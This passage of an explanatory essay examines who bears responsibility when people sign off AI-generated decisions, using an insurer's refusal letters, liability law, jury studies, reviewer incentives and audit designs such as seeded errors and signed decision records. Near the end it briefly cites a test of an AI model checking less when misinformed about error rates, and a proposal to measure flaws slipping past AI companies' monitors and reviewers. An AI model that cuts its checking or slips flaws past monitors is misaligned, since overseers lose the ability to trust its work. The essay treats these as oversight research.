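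Thompson didn't think this excused them. He wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and what they could have known. The Robodebt investigations showed that this is possible by naming officials who had misled others, but those investigations took years and had powers that no patient has. So the gap is usually practical, because several people deserve some of the blame but the patient can't find out who they are.

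### The signer

The simplest solution is to hold whoever adopts an output responsible for it. The patient then knows whom to ask, and the signer can't blame the computer. Professional bodies and insurers often take this view. In a dispute that Law360 reported, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association complained that guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm from AI tools. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* (2026), which gives a malpractice insurer's perspective, tells doctors that they are liable if they sign off on an AI system's mistaken reading.

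The rule is fair to a lawyer who files invented cases, because the lawyer could easily have looked them up. It is much less fair to someone who had no realistic way to find the error. Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, warns that doctors may be accused of negligence if they reject good AI advice, and may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, if they follow bad advice (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*).

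The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has a similar term, the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 article that a human operator who had little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators gave her distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, since she could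 have watched the road, but she was the only person the criminal courts punished, even though she had the least say over how the car worked.

To tell fair blame from scapegoating, we can ask whether a careful person with the same time, information and authority would have caught the error. By this test the medical director isn't to blame for missing the nurse's note in fifteen seconds. But he could have refused to approve letters at that speed, or complained about it, and instead he kept signing medical findings he hadn't checked. He should answer for that, but not for the whole of the patient's injury.

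Signers seem to feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two or more, and having four or six actions instead of two brought no significant increase in felt responsibility.

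The participants didn't shift the missing responsibility to the company that made the AI. They rated the developer about the same however many options they had. This was a game with no real victims, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, the result suggests a way to abuse signatures. Faas and colleagues point out that a designer could add a sham alternative to keep the human feeling responsible. A "reject" button that nobody has time to use would be an example.

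### Control without judging the terms

Walton thinks a signer can have a lot of control over a decision without having made it in the way that matters. His example is a recruiter whose software ranks job applicants by how likely they are to become "high performers". She can override any ranking, her employer encourages her to do so, and everyone can see that she signed. But she never considered what should count as high performance. The supplier's choice of target and the firm's old hiring records had already settled that. Unlike Elish's operator, she has control, but she lacks what Walton calls authorship, meaning that she never exercised judgment over the standard she was applying.

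The refusal letter may contain a hidden standard of this kind. Suppose the system learned from past patients and predicts the day similar people went home. Some went home because they had recovered, and others because an insurer stopped paying. The prediction then describes what usually happened, but the letter presents it as the day this patient no longer needs care. The director could reject any individual letter, but he might work there for years without anyone asking him whether the usual stay was the right length.

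Walton is replying to the popular view in the ethics of automation that people stay responsible for a system if they keep "meaningful human control" over it. On this view, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and somebody must understand it well enough to answer for it. Defenders could object that a hiring tool with a bad definition of merit already fails the first requirement. Walton answers that this doesn't settle the question, because somebody still has to decide which reasons are relevant.

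A more practical objection is that professionals apply other people's standards all the time. A benefits official didn't write the statute, and a radiologist didn't invent the scale she uses to rate a mammogram. They would make very few decisions if each had to work out the standard afresh. Walton largely accepts this, since he allows someone further up to make the judgment, as long as that person makes it for this use and will defend it. At the insurer, that should be a named executive who decided that the usual stay was an acceptable test of medical need. The executive would then answer for the test, and the director for applying it to this patient.

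Without such a person, Walton expects the blame to run "downhill" to whoever is most junior and easiest to replace. He argues from a hypothetical case, and the evidence from real cases is mixed. The Tempe crash fits his prediction. In the Dutch childcare scandal and Robodebt, however, ministers and senior officials took much of the public blame, though only after the harm had become a national scandal.

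### The institution and the supplier

The argument for holding the institution responsible is that it controls most of what determines whether a signer can do the job. The insurer decided how many letters the director would get, what he would see on his screen and what would happen to him if he fell behind. It also keeps the money that faster refusals save, and it sees enough cases to notice a pattern of errors. California's legislature seems to have accepted this argument. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, report that new state laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, answer for how AI performs in patient care.

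The insurer can't repair the software, though. If the system drops nursing notes because of how the supplier built it, every customer has the same problem, and only the supplier can fix it for all of them. Often only the supplier knows how the system performed in testing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* (2026) describes lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI features in 2021. Two patients who had strokes after surgery are suing, and one alleges that the system misreported the position of the instruments. Acclarent denies the claims, and its owner says no evidence connects the AI to the injuries. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over redacted parts of its documents. Those documents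 may show what the company knew, which the surgeons could not have found out themselves.

Suppliers usually reply that a professional makes the final decision. That argument worked in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a Supreme Court of Alabama case about a heart-screening program. The estate of Joshua Sampson, who was screened at a clinic in 2015 and later died, sued the software company HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors. In testimony that FindLaw reproduces, a HeartWise witness said that the program marked each result "normal" or "abnormal" and that no independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic. He said HeartWise did not exercise "any sort of clinical judgment". Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

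A supplier with such a licence benefits from the signature whether or not the signer checks anything. It therefore has no financial reason to ask how much time its customers give their reviewers, and some reason to avoid finding out. The defence is fair if the doctor could readily have seen that the output was wrong, but weak if the supplier marketed the product as a way to save the doctor from looking.

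### Who pays under existing law

To win damages for negligence, an injured person generally has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in that position would have been, and so caused her injury. If an employee was negligent at work, the employer normally has to pay too, even if it did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it usually means the injured person can sue someone who is able to pay.

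It can also make the hip patient's claim harder. If a reasonable director would have opened her file, the director was negligent and the insurer pays. But a court trying to be fair to him might excuse him because nobody could have found the note in the time he had. The insurer then has no employee's negligence to pay for, and the patient must show that the insurer was itself negligent in running the queue that way. She can do that only if the law lets her sue the institution for its own failings. In the United States, federal law also overrides many claims over refused cover, as it did most of the claims in the nH Predict case.

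The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue suppliers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points to the directive's duties to disclose evidence and its rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, one of which helps the injured person when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

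The directive also weakens the "final decision" defence. A supplier can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it can't pay her less because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. So the director's careless click would not reduce what the supplier owed the patient, although the supplier might later try to recover part of the money from the insurer.

She would still have to show that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A system that is wrong for one patient in a hundred may not be defective. The directive covers only death, injury and damage to property or data, so a family that wrongly lost a childcare benefit could not recover the money under it.

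A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue for negligence by easing access to evidence and letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI produced. The European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer says that no replacement is planned. The directive might not have helped the hip patient, because its recitals excluded harm from a human assessment in which the AI had only given advice, reasoning that the claimant could trace such harm to a person. If a court had accepted the signature as proof of a human assessment, the directive would not have covered her. She now gets more help with evidence against the supplier than against the insurer that set up the queue.

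Phillips reports that a court in England and Wales has held that software is not a "product" under the 1987 Consumer Protection Act, although the law isn't fully settled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, thinks the Act would apply to AI inside a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but broadly not to standalone AI. An injured patient would mostly have to rely on negligence. Phillips sees some merit in this, because courts can fit negligence to the facts of each case, whereas strict liability could put all the blame on the manufacturer. Many countries have no specific rules. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* (2026) cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the organisation's European region had liability standards for errors by medical AI.

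Liability is of little use to a patient if the defendant can't pay. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add new exclusions for generative AI to the general liability policies they sell to businesses. But medical malpractice insurance is separate, and Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports that Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has obtained its own. She also quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, who describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for AI agents. He says that for now the health system is responsible.

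Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, has modelled what happens when insurers withdraw. In his model, a company sells human-backed AI work and promises to pay if the work fails, but the customer collects only if she can prove the failure. If she can prove it half the time, the company must promise twice her loss to cover it on average. But a company can't credibly promise more than it and its insurers can pay, and courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss. Without insurance, some companies can no longer promise enough to show that their human review is real. Bauer finds that courts might then settle into enforcing only the actual loss, and that restoring the insurance might not change this for a long time. He based the model's values on legal sources and an earlier paper of his, not on estimates from data. He also knows of no court that has yet accepted the interest such a promise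 would protect.

### The American Medical Association's division

In October 2026, the AMA published a proposal for dividing responsibility when clinical AI harms patients. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that it assigns distinct duties to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy their tools. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be patients' safeguard against harmful AI when so much about the technology is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the proposal targets indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to pay if somebody sues over the supplier's product.

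A separate AMA framework, from 13 October, covers AI that performs clinical functions with some independence. Kallur writes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that, under this framework, accountability should depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. For the refusal letter, these sensible criteria point fairly clearly to the insurer, which had all four or could easily have had them. The director had the authority to stop the letter, but he had little control over the queue and may not have known how often the system dropped nursing notes. The supplier knew the most about the software but knew nothing about this patient.

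In November the AMA's House of Delegates went further. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* (2026) reports that the association will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation. It also wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable for defective products. Bettelheim adds that AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and that an organisation that makes doctors use a particular product would be responsible for the resulting errors. Nashville Medical News reported that an earlier AMA policy had already assigned "all applicable liability" to whoever mandates the use of AI.

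The AMA represents doctors, so we should expect it to propose that others pay. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor the systems, while the device makers' trade group opposes extra monitoring that ignores a product's actual risk. The AMA's plan is better than one that only shifts the cost, because its insurance requirement would also protect the patient.

The plan protects physicians who use a tool "as intended", but the supplier writes the instructions and could easily define intended use to include verifying every output. A physician who missed an error would then have misused the product. To prevent this, a law would have to take into account whether verification was feasible in the conditions that the supplier advertised and the hospital created.

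### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few real malpractice cases have tested whether doctors need protection when they reject AI advice, but researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a case in which an AI system advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected it and gave the standard dose. Following normal practice is usually a doctor's best defence, and the AI's advice seems to have weakened that defence in this experiment.

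In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it. Jurors reacted similarly to a missed lung cancer. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist in the brain bleed case.

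These participants read short descriptions, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation, and most real claims settle before trial. Blaming someone who ignored a correct warning is reasonable up to a point, but jurors hear only about the overrides that went wrong. Northwell Health's radiologists were usually right when they overruled the software, but no patient sues over a correct override. A radiologist worried about wrong overrides can protect herself by agreeing with the software more often, and her patients then lose some of the correct ones.

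The AMA's proposed protection would remove that pressure. It would also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan, unless the law covered only doctors who had considered the advice and recorded a reason.

### What the signer gains by checking

Penalties affect how carefully people check as well as who pays afterwards. The earlier test of whether checking is worth a signer's while used the size of a penalty and the chance of getting it. It is convenient here to combine them into *L*, the average personal cost to the signer of a missed error, counting the many errors that nobody traces to him. Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong, *d* the extra share of errors that a careful check catches compared with a glance, and *c* the cost to him of the careful check. A self-interested signer checks carefully if

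*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

or, rearranged, if *L* > *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*).

Suppose a careful check takes $20 worth of the director's effort and catches an extra half of the errors. The table shows how large *L* must be before and after the supplier makes the system ten times more accurate. In the last row, one missed error in twenty comes back to him, as before.

| | Earlier system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
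| Chance that a draft is wrong (*p*) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Careful checks for each extra error caught | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average personal cost needed (*L*) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Penalty needed for each traced error | $40,000 | $400,000 |

A better system thus weakens the signer's reason to check it, even though the checks may still be useful. Suppose a wrong refusal does $50,000 worth of harm. With the improved system, a careful check still prevents $50 of harm on average (0.002 × 0.5 × $50,000) and costs only $20. If the director's own *L* is $5,000, the check is worth $50 to him under the earlier system but only $5 under the improved one. That is less than the check costs, so he will stop making checks that patients still need.

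Legislators could try to restore his motivation by raising *L*, but few salaried reviewers could pay $400,000, and raising a penalty beyond what somebody owns doesn't deter them any further. If an insurer or employer pays on the director's behalf, the penalty hardly affects him. He also doesn't control *c*. The $20 assumes that he is free to spend ten minutes on a file. If those ten minutes put him behind a target and he could lose his job, *c* is far higher than $20, and the sensible response to a higher penalty is to resign. The insurer can then hire somebody less cautious or more desperate.

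Those who stay may protect themselves by overturning any refusal that looks doubtful, without checking it. When only 0.2% of refusals are wrong, most of the refusals they overturn will have been correct, and other members will pay for the extra care through their premiums. A doctor judged by Bernstein's mock jurors has the opposite incentive, to go along with the AI's warning and order the biopsy.

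The insurer has more options than a director, who can only decide how long to look at the next letter. Suppose the insurer sends 10,000 refusals a year with the improved system, so that 20 are wrong and do $1 million of harm. Careful checks on all 10,000 would cost $200,000 and prevent ten wrong letters, or $500,000 of harm. If the insurer had to pay for the harm, it would want the checks and would have to give its directors time to make them. It might also find something cheaper, such as spending $50,000 to get nursing notes into the system. If that halved the errors, it would prevent the same ten wrong letters for a quarter of the price. The insurer could also have directors concentrate on patients with a recent fall, or press the supplier to fix the system.

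Institutional liability has a weakness too, because most people who get a wrong letter never claim. If one in twenty did, the insurer would expect to pay $50,000 a year for $1 million of harm. The checks would cost $200,000 and save it only $25,000, so it would skip them. Liability can work only if more errors come to light or the insurer pays more than the loss in the cases that do. Regulators can sometimes impose larger sums, as the Dutch authority did with Uber.

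The director would still be partly accountable if the insurer paid. A medical board could discipline him for approving files unread when he had time to read them, or for claiming to have made a check he hadn't made. He controls both, and a board can punish them whether or not a patient was harmed. He would also owe the patient an explanation, and an insurer that had to pay for his mistakes would have some reason to make sure he could give one.

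## How can review be designed and checked so that the signature reflects judgment?

An insurer that wants its medical director to explain a refusal has to give him time to form a view of it first. Suppose the system drafts 1,200 decisions a day and a proper check takes eight minutes on average. The checks would take 160 hours a day, so if a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the insurer needs 27 reviewers. With only five, they would have an average of 90 seconds per case, and neither training nor better screen design would make that enough time for a proper check.

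The insurer can hire 22 more physicians, send its five physicians fewer cases, or admit that nobody properly reviews most of the decisions. Most other measures are cheap by comparison, but they do little good until the insurer makes this choice.

### Before the drafts reach a reviewer

Five reviewers, spending eight minutes on each case, can review 225 cases a day, a little under a fifth of the total. The insurer could reserve them for proposed refusals and let the software approve continued care on its own, since a wrong approval mostly costs money and a wrong refusal can put a patient back in hospital. California's law allows this because it restricts software only when the software would deny, delay or modify care. If the system proposed 300 refusals one day, 75 would have to wait, and cover should continue until a physician reviewed them. The insurer would pay for some unneeded nights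 in a clinic, which would give it a reason to employ enough reviewers.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises against relying on the system itself to pick out difficult cases. A system may not detect that a case is unusual, or may have no mechanism for handing it over. For example, a prediction that leaves out the patient's fall could still have a high confidence score. It would be safer to select cases by facts that don't depend on the prediction, such as a recent fall or an objection from the treating doctor, and to add some at random.

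The EDPS points out that under random sampling, reviewers usually see decisions that have already taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no check. Sampling therefore suits the software's approvals much better than its refusals. The EDPS also recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny of high-risk or low-confidence cases.

Reviewers also need to know how often the system is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how the stated error rate affected an AI model that checked drafts for a single wrong figure. Looking up one line took three minutes and missing an error wasted ten hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes). In one test, 30% of drafts contained an error, but the researchers told the model that only 3% did. It looked up about seven fewer lines per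 draft than when it was given the true rate. People may respond differently, but an insurer that gives its reviewers a supplier's inflated accuracy figure will probably lead them to check less.

Warnings are easy to give and seem to help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI system's biases. The EDPS also recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during their training, which research suggests can reduce automation bias. For the medical director, a few real letters that left out a fall would probably be more useful than a slide saying that AI makes mistakes.

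The reviewer must also be able to reject a draft without being penalized. The EDPS describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI system's fair recommendations than its unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests first, even when nobody had stated them. A policy that permits overrides is therefore not enough. An insurer should drop any target that ties the end of cover to the predicted day, and let a director stop taking cases when the time per case falls below an agreed minimum, even though this will sometimes cost the insurer money.

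### While the reviewer works

The most direct way to get a reviewer's own judgment is to ask for it before showing the AI's answer. Psychologists call this a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response so that people think about the decision. A pilot's checklist is another example.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

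When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its explanation at once picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, still well below the 49% that people with no AI got on the same questions. The experiment didn't find that deciding first worked better than waiting or clicking.

Across all the questions, however, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct against 56% without it. The averages imply that people in the forcing designs did somewhat worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people in this experiment rely less on correct advice. This could still be a good trade for the refusal letters, because a missed error does more harm than a wrongful override, but it would be a poor one where the two do equal harm.

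Participants also gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cautions that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did about equally well whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs.

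Deciding first may suit the director better than these results suggest, because his main problem is omissions. If he has to answer "Can she manage at home on day 17?" before the draft appears, he has to open the nursing notes, which record the fall. But reading them takes up much of the time the software was meant to save. Time also seems to be an obstacle for ophthalmologists, judging by the title of a 2023 study of their views on ways to reduce the pull of AI advice, *If I Had All the Time in the World*.

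The screen can save some of that time by showing evidence as well as a conclusion. But an explanation doesn't always help, because people may take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. According to *AI Watchdog*, five experiments with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people who looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected short texts accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and a full explanation worked better still.

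The letter should link each statement to the entry in the records that supports it. Links can't reveal omissions, so the screen could also list recent entries that the draft did not use, with falls, fevers and new medicines at the top. The director could find a nurse's note in that list within seconds.

Rejecting a draft should take no more effort than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Some only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work corrected fewer figures and accepted more of the errors.

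They also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues accounted for who the participants were and how long they took. The extra work seems to have changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number. An insurer could deliberately use this to get more refusals approved, by requiring three paragraphs of reasons to reject a draft refusal but only one click to approve it. Requiring one sentence for either decision would remove the imbalance. At 30 seconds each, writing 225 sentences a day would take the team just under two hours, so it would handle about 14 fewer cases a day.

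Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, but the offer had no effect. The bonus was only 75 pence, for the top tenth, so a larger one might work. Even so, more motivation won't necessarily help people see an error they find hard to recognise.

### At the moment of signing

Mathematicians who review AI-generated proofs have found a way to report what they did that is more informative than the two buttons on most approval screens. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. The review project asked reviewers to state the scope of their work, any important help from AI, and what they remained unsure about. One reviewer recalculated a central constant and found the argument consistent, but would not claim to have rederived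 every estimate.

The audit distinguishes between errors, unjustified steps and "verification incomplete", which means the checking didn't go deep enough for a verdict either way. Sienicki and Sienicki used the last label for a proof whose analytic passages one reviewer found too compressed to check fully. Nobody had shown the proof to be wrong, but calling it verified would have been misleading.

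A medical director also needs a way to say "I can't confirm this". If he can only approve or reject, he will probably approve a doubtful case at the end of the day. A third button could keep the patient's cover running and send the file to somebody with more time. When he signs an approval, he should briefly state which records he read and what he left unchecked. An insurer's lawyers may dislike this, because a statement that he read only the draft would be strong evidence against the company, and the patient could use it.

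### After the letters go out

The errors that reach patients are among the approvals, but institutions naturally look at overrides because they involve a disagreement to settle. An insurer that audits only its directors' overrides will miss those errors, just as Northwell Health's study missed the clots that neither the software nor the radiologist had reported.

In a better audit, an experienced physician reviews the files of randomly selected approved refusals without seeing the letter or the first decision. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. The parallel form is slower but keeps the second reader from simply agreeing with the first.

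If the insurer audits 150 approved refusals and finds no errors, that is decent evidence that fewer than 2% of approved refusals are wrong, provided that the auditor would have recognised the errors. If 2% were wrong, a sample of 150 would contain three errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.98 to the power of 150). At 20 minutes a file, the audit takes 50 hours, or about eight days of one reviewer's time.

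Appeals also provide evidence, though few patients appeal. Each reversal should go to the director who signed the decision, with the note he missed, and to whoever can fix the software. The EDPS also recommends giving people an easy way to report errors and telling them what changed as a result.

Someone has to look for patterns that the director can't see from one file. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into three layers in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, as a radiologist corrects one patient's report. Systemic overseers watch many outputs over time and may retrain the system or redesign the work. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. The director at the insurer is a real-time overseer. If the system starts dropping nursing notes after an update, a systemic overseer should notice before fifty directors each miss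 a dropped note.

The insurer must also keep its reviewers in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. In its illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% while the checker works, but it still catches 75.0% when the checker first fails because it had more reason to keep its people in practice. These figures come from assumptions, not observed workplaces, but it is plausible that a better checker weakens the incentive to maintain human skill.

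Other industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan note that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A medical director could decide a few cases each week without an AI draft and take an unaided test once a year. Ten such cases a week, at 15 minutes each, would take two and a half hours.

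### Could an outsider tell?

A regulator or a patient's lawyer will want evidence that the director exercised judgment. Review times are the easiest to collect. If he approved forty refusals in ten minutes and had not opened the files earlier, he didn't review them. A longer time is much weaker evidence that he did, because he may have left a file open without reading it. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although slower participants did better once the analysis accounted for other differences between them. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones.

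Written reasons are better evidence of judgment, especially if they mention a fact from the file that the draft left out. The same sentence repeated in forty refusals is a bad sign, but varied wording proves little now that software can produce it. An auditor could instead choose a few recent cases and ask the director to explain the decisions using the file but not the letter. That would show whether he can judge such cases, but not whether he did so when he signed.

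Seeded errors are the best test because they measure what reviewers catch during ordinary work. Airports already use them in Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes as software that adds fictional weapons or other threats, at unpredictable intervals, to the X-ray images that security staff are screening. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one, so the method also trains them.

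For refusals, the insurer could take a closed case for which two physicians had agreed on the right answer, change the identifying details, and delete the fall from the draft but leave it in the file. The case would enter the queue like any other, but no real patient would be waiting for the decision. If the director approved the draft, the system would show him the nurse's note and stop the letter.

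Suppose the directors catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, a detection rate of 40%. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50, or about 6.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 26% to 54%. Narrowing it to five points either side would take about 370 seeded errors.

If one case in every hundred is a seed, a team that handles 225 cases a day needs about 22 working days to see 50 seeds. A single director who handles 45 cases a day needs 111 working days, or around five months. The results are therefore more useful for judging the queue as a whole than for ranking individual directors, since one who caught 27 of 50 seeds might be no better than one who caught 20.

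Catching errors isn't enough, since a director who rejected every draft would catch all of them. Gan and Gan recommend including correct cases too and calculating a standard measure of how well someone tells right from wrong:

*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(wrongful override rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, and *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") is how far apart correct and wrong drafts appear to the reviewer. A director who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct drafts has a *d′* of about 2.1. A colleague who catches 60% but wrongly overrides 10% has a *d′* of about 1.5. The colleague catches more errors by being more suspicious, but is worse at telling wrong drafts from correct ones.

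The extra suspicion can create a lot of work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly queried 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers of 10,000 letters with 300 errors would catch 132 of them and query 970 correct letters, and someone would have to look at all 1,102.

The detection rate also depends on which errors are seeded. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the task's rules. An insurer could therefore report a high detection rate by planting spelling mistakes. Somebody independent should choose the seeds, starting with errors found through audits and appeals. As Gan and Gan note, seeded errors can't measure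 how well people catch errors that nobody thought to seed.

A rate measured for one version of the software may not hold for the next. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that stricter security settings reduced false matches in face recognition systems, but that people had more trouble spotting the ones that remained. Two systems with similar error rates also differed in how easily people could spot their mistakes. After a major update, an insurer should collect new errors and test again.

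*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of seeded flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers, and the time from an AI agent's action to a human remedy. An insurer could similarly publish the share of seeded wrong refusals that would have reached a patient. Patients and regulators could learn more from this figure than from an assurance that a doctor reviews every case.

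### What the decision record should hold

Seeded errors show how a group of reviewers usually performs, but a patient with a broken hip needs a decision record to know what happened in her case. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI system, what the clinician had seen and whether it was still possible to intervene. Royce Priem replied that nobody can reconstruct either fact later unless the system recorded it at the time.

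Sienicki and Sienicki give an example of why it matters what a reviewer sees on the screen. A reviewer of one proof objected to what looked like a clear error. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection made sense for the formula on the screen, but the authors had not written that formula. If the insurer stores the full file but not the director's view of it, nobody will be able to tell whether he ignored the nurse's note or was never shown it.

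| Item | What the insurer stores | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version and settings that produced the draft | Which other letters may share the fault |
| Output | The unaltered draft, the predicted day and any confidence score | What the system contributed |
| Screen | What the director could see, and which records he opened | Whether he had a fair chance to find the note |
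| First view | His answer before the draft appeared | Whether the draft changed his mind |
| Changes | Every edit between the draft and the letter | What he contributed to the wording |
| Reasons | Why he approved, rejected or referred the case | Whether his decision fits the evidence |
| Conditions | The time, his caseload that day, and whether he could still stop the letter | Whether he had real power to change the outcome |

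The insurer writes this record and might later want to change it. Layered cryptographic signatures make such changes detectable. Kornai's design for research papers, still a plan in May 2026, stacks signed human edits on the AI's draft, and it would suit refusal letters too. Software calculates a hash of each layer, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each person who edits the draft signs their edits, the time and the hash of the layer below, so the signature covers everything underneath it and nothing added later.

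An insurer could store the whole decision record this way and send the final hash to an outside timestamp service the same day. If the insurer later changed the draft or added a reason, the record's hash would no longer match the timestamped one. The insurer could still have left something out of the original record, so the software that captures the screen also needs independent inspection.

The signature itself proves little about the director. Condrey (2026), in *Witnessd*, notes that a digital signature shows that someone held the key, not that the person created the text. Condrey's system aims to prove that a human typed a document. It uses a secret to calculate delays of a few thousandths of a second or less, adds them between keystrokes and records them. In tests, it accepted all 1,000 genuine records and rejected all 30,000 forgeries. Condrey acknowledges, however, that a person who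 retyped an AI's answer would also produce a genuine record. Cryptography can establish that nobody has changed the letter since the director's key released it, but not that he typed it or gave the notes any thought.

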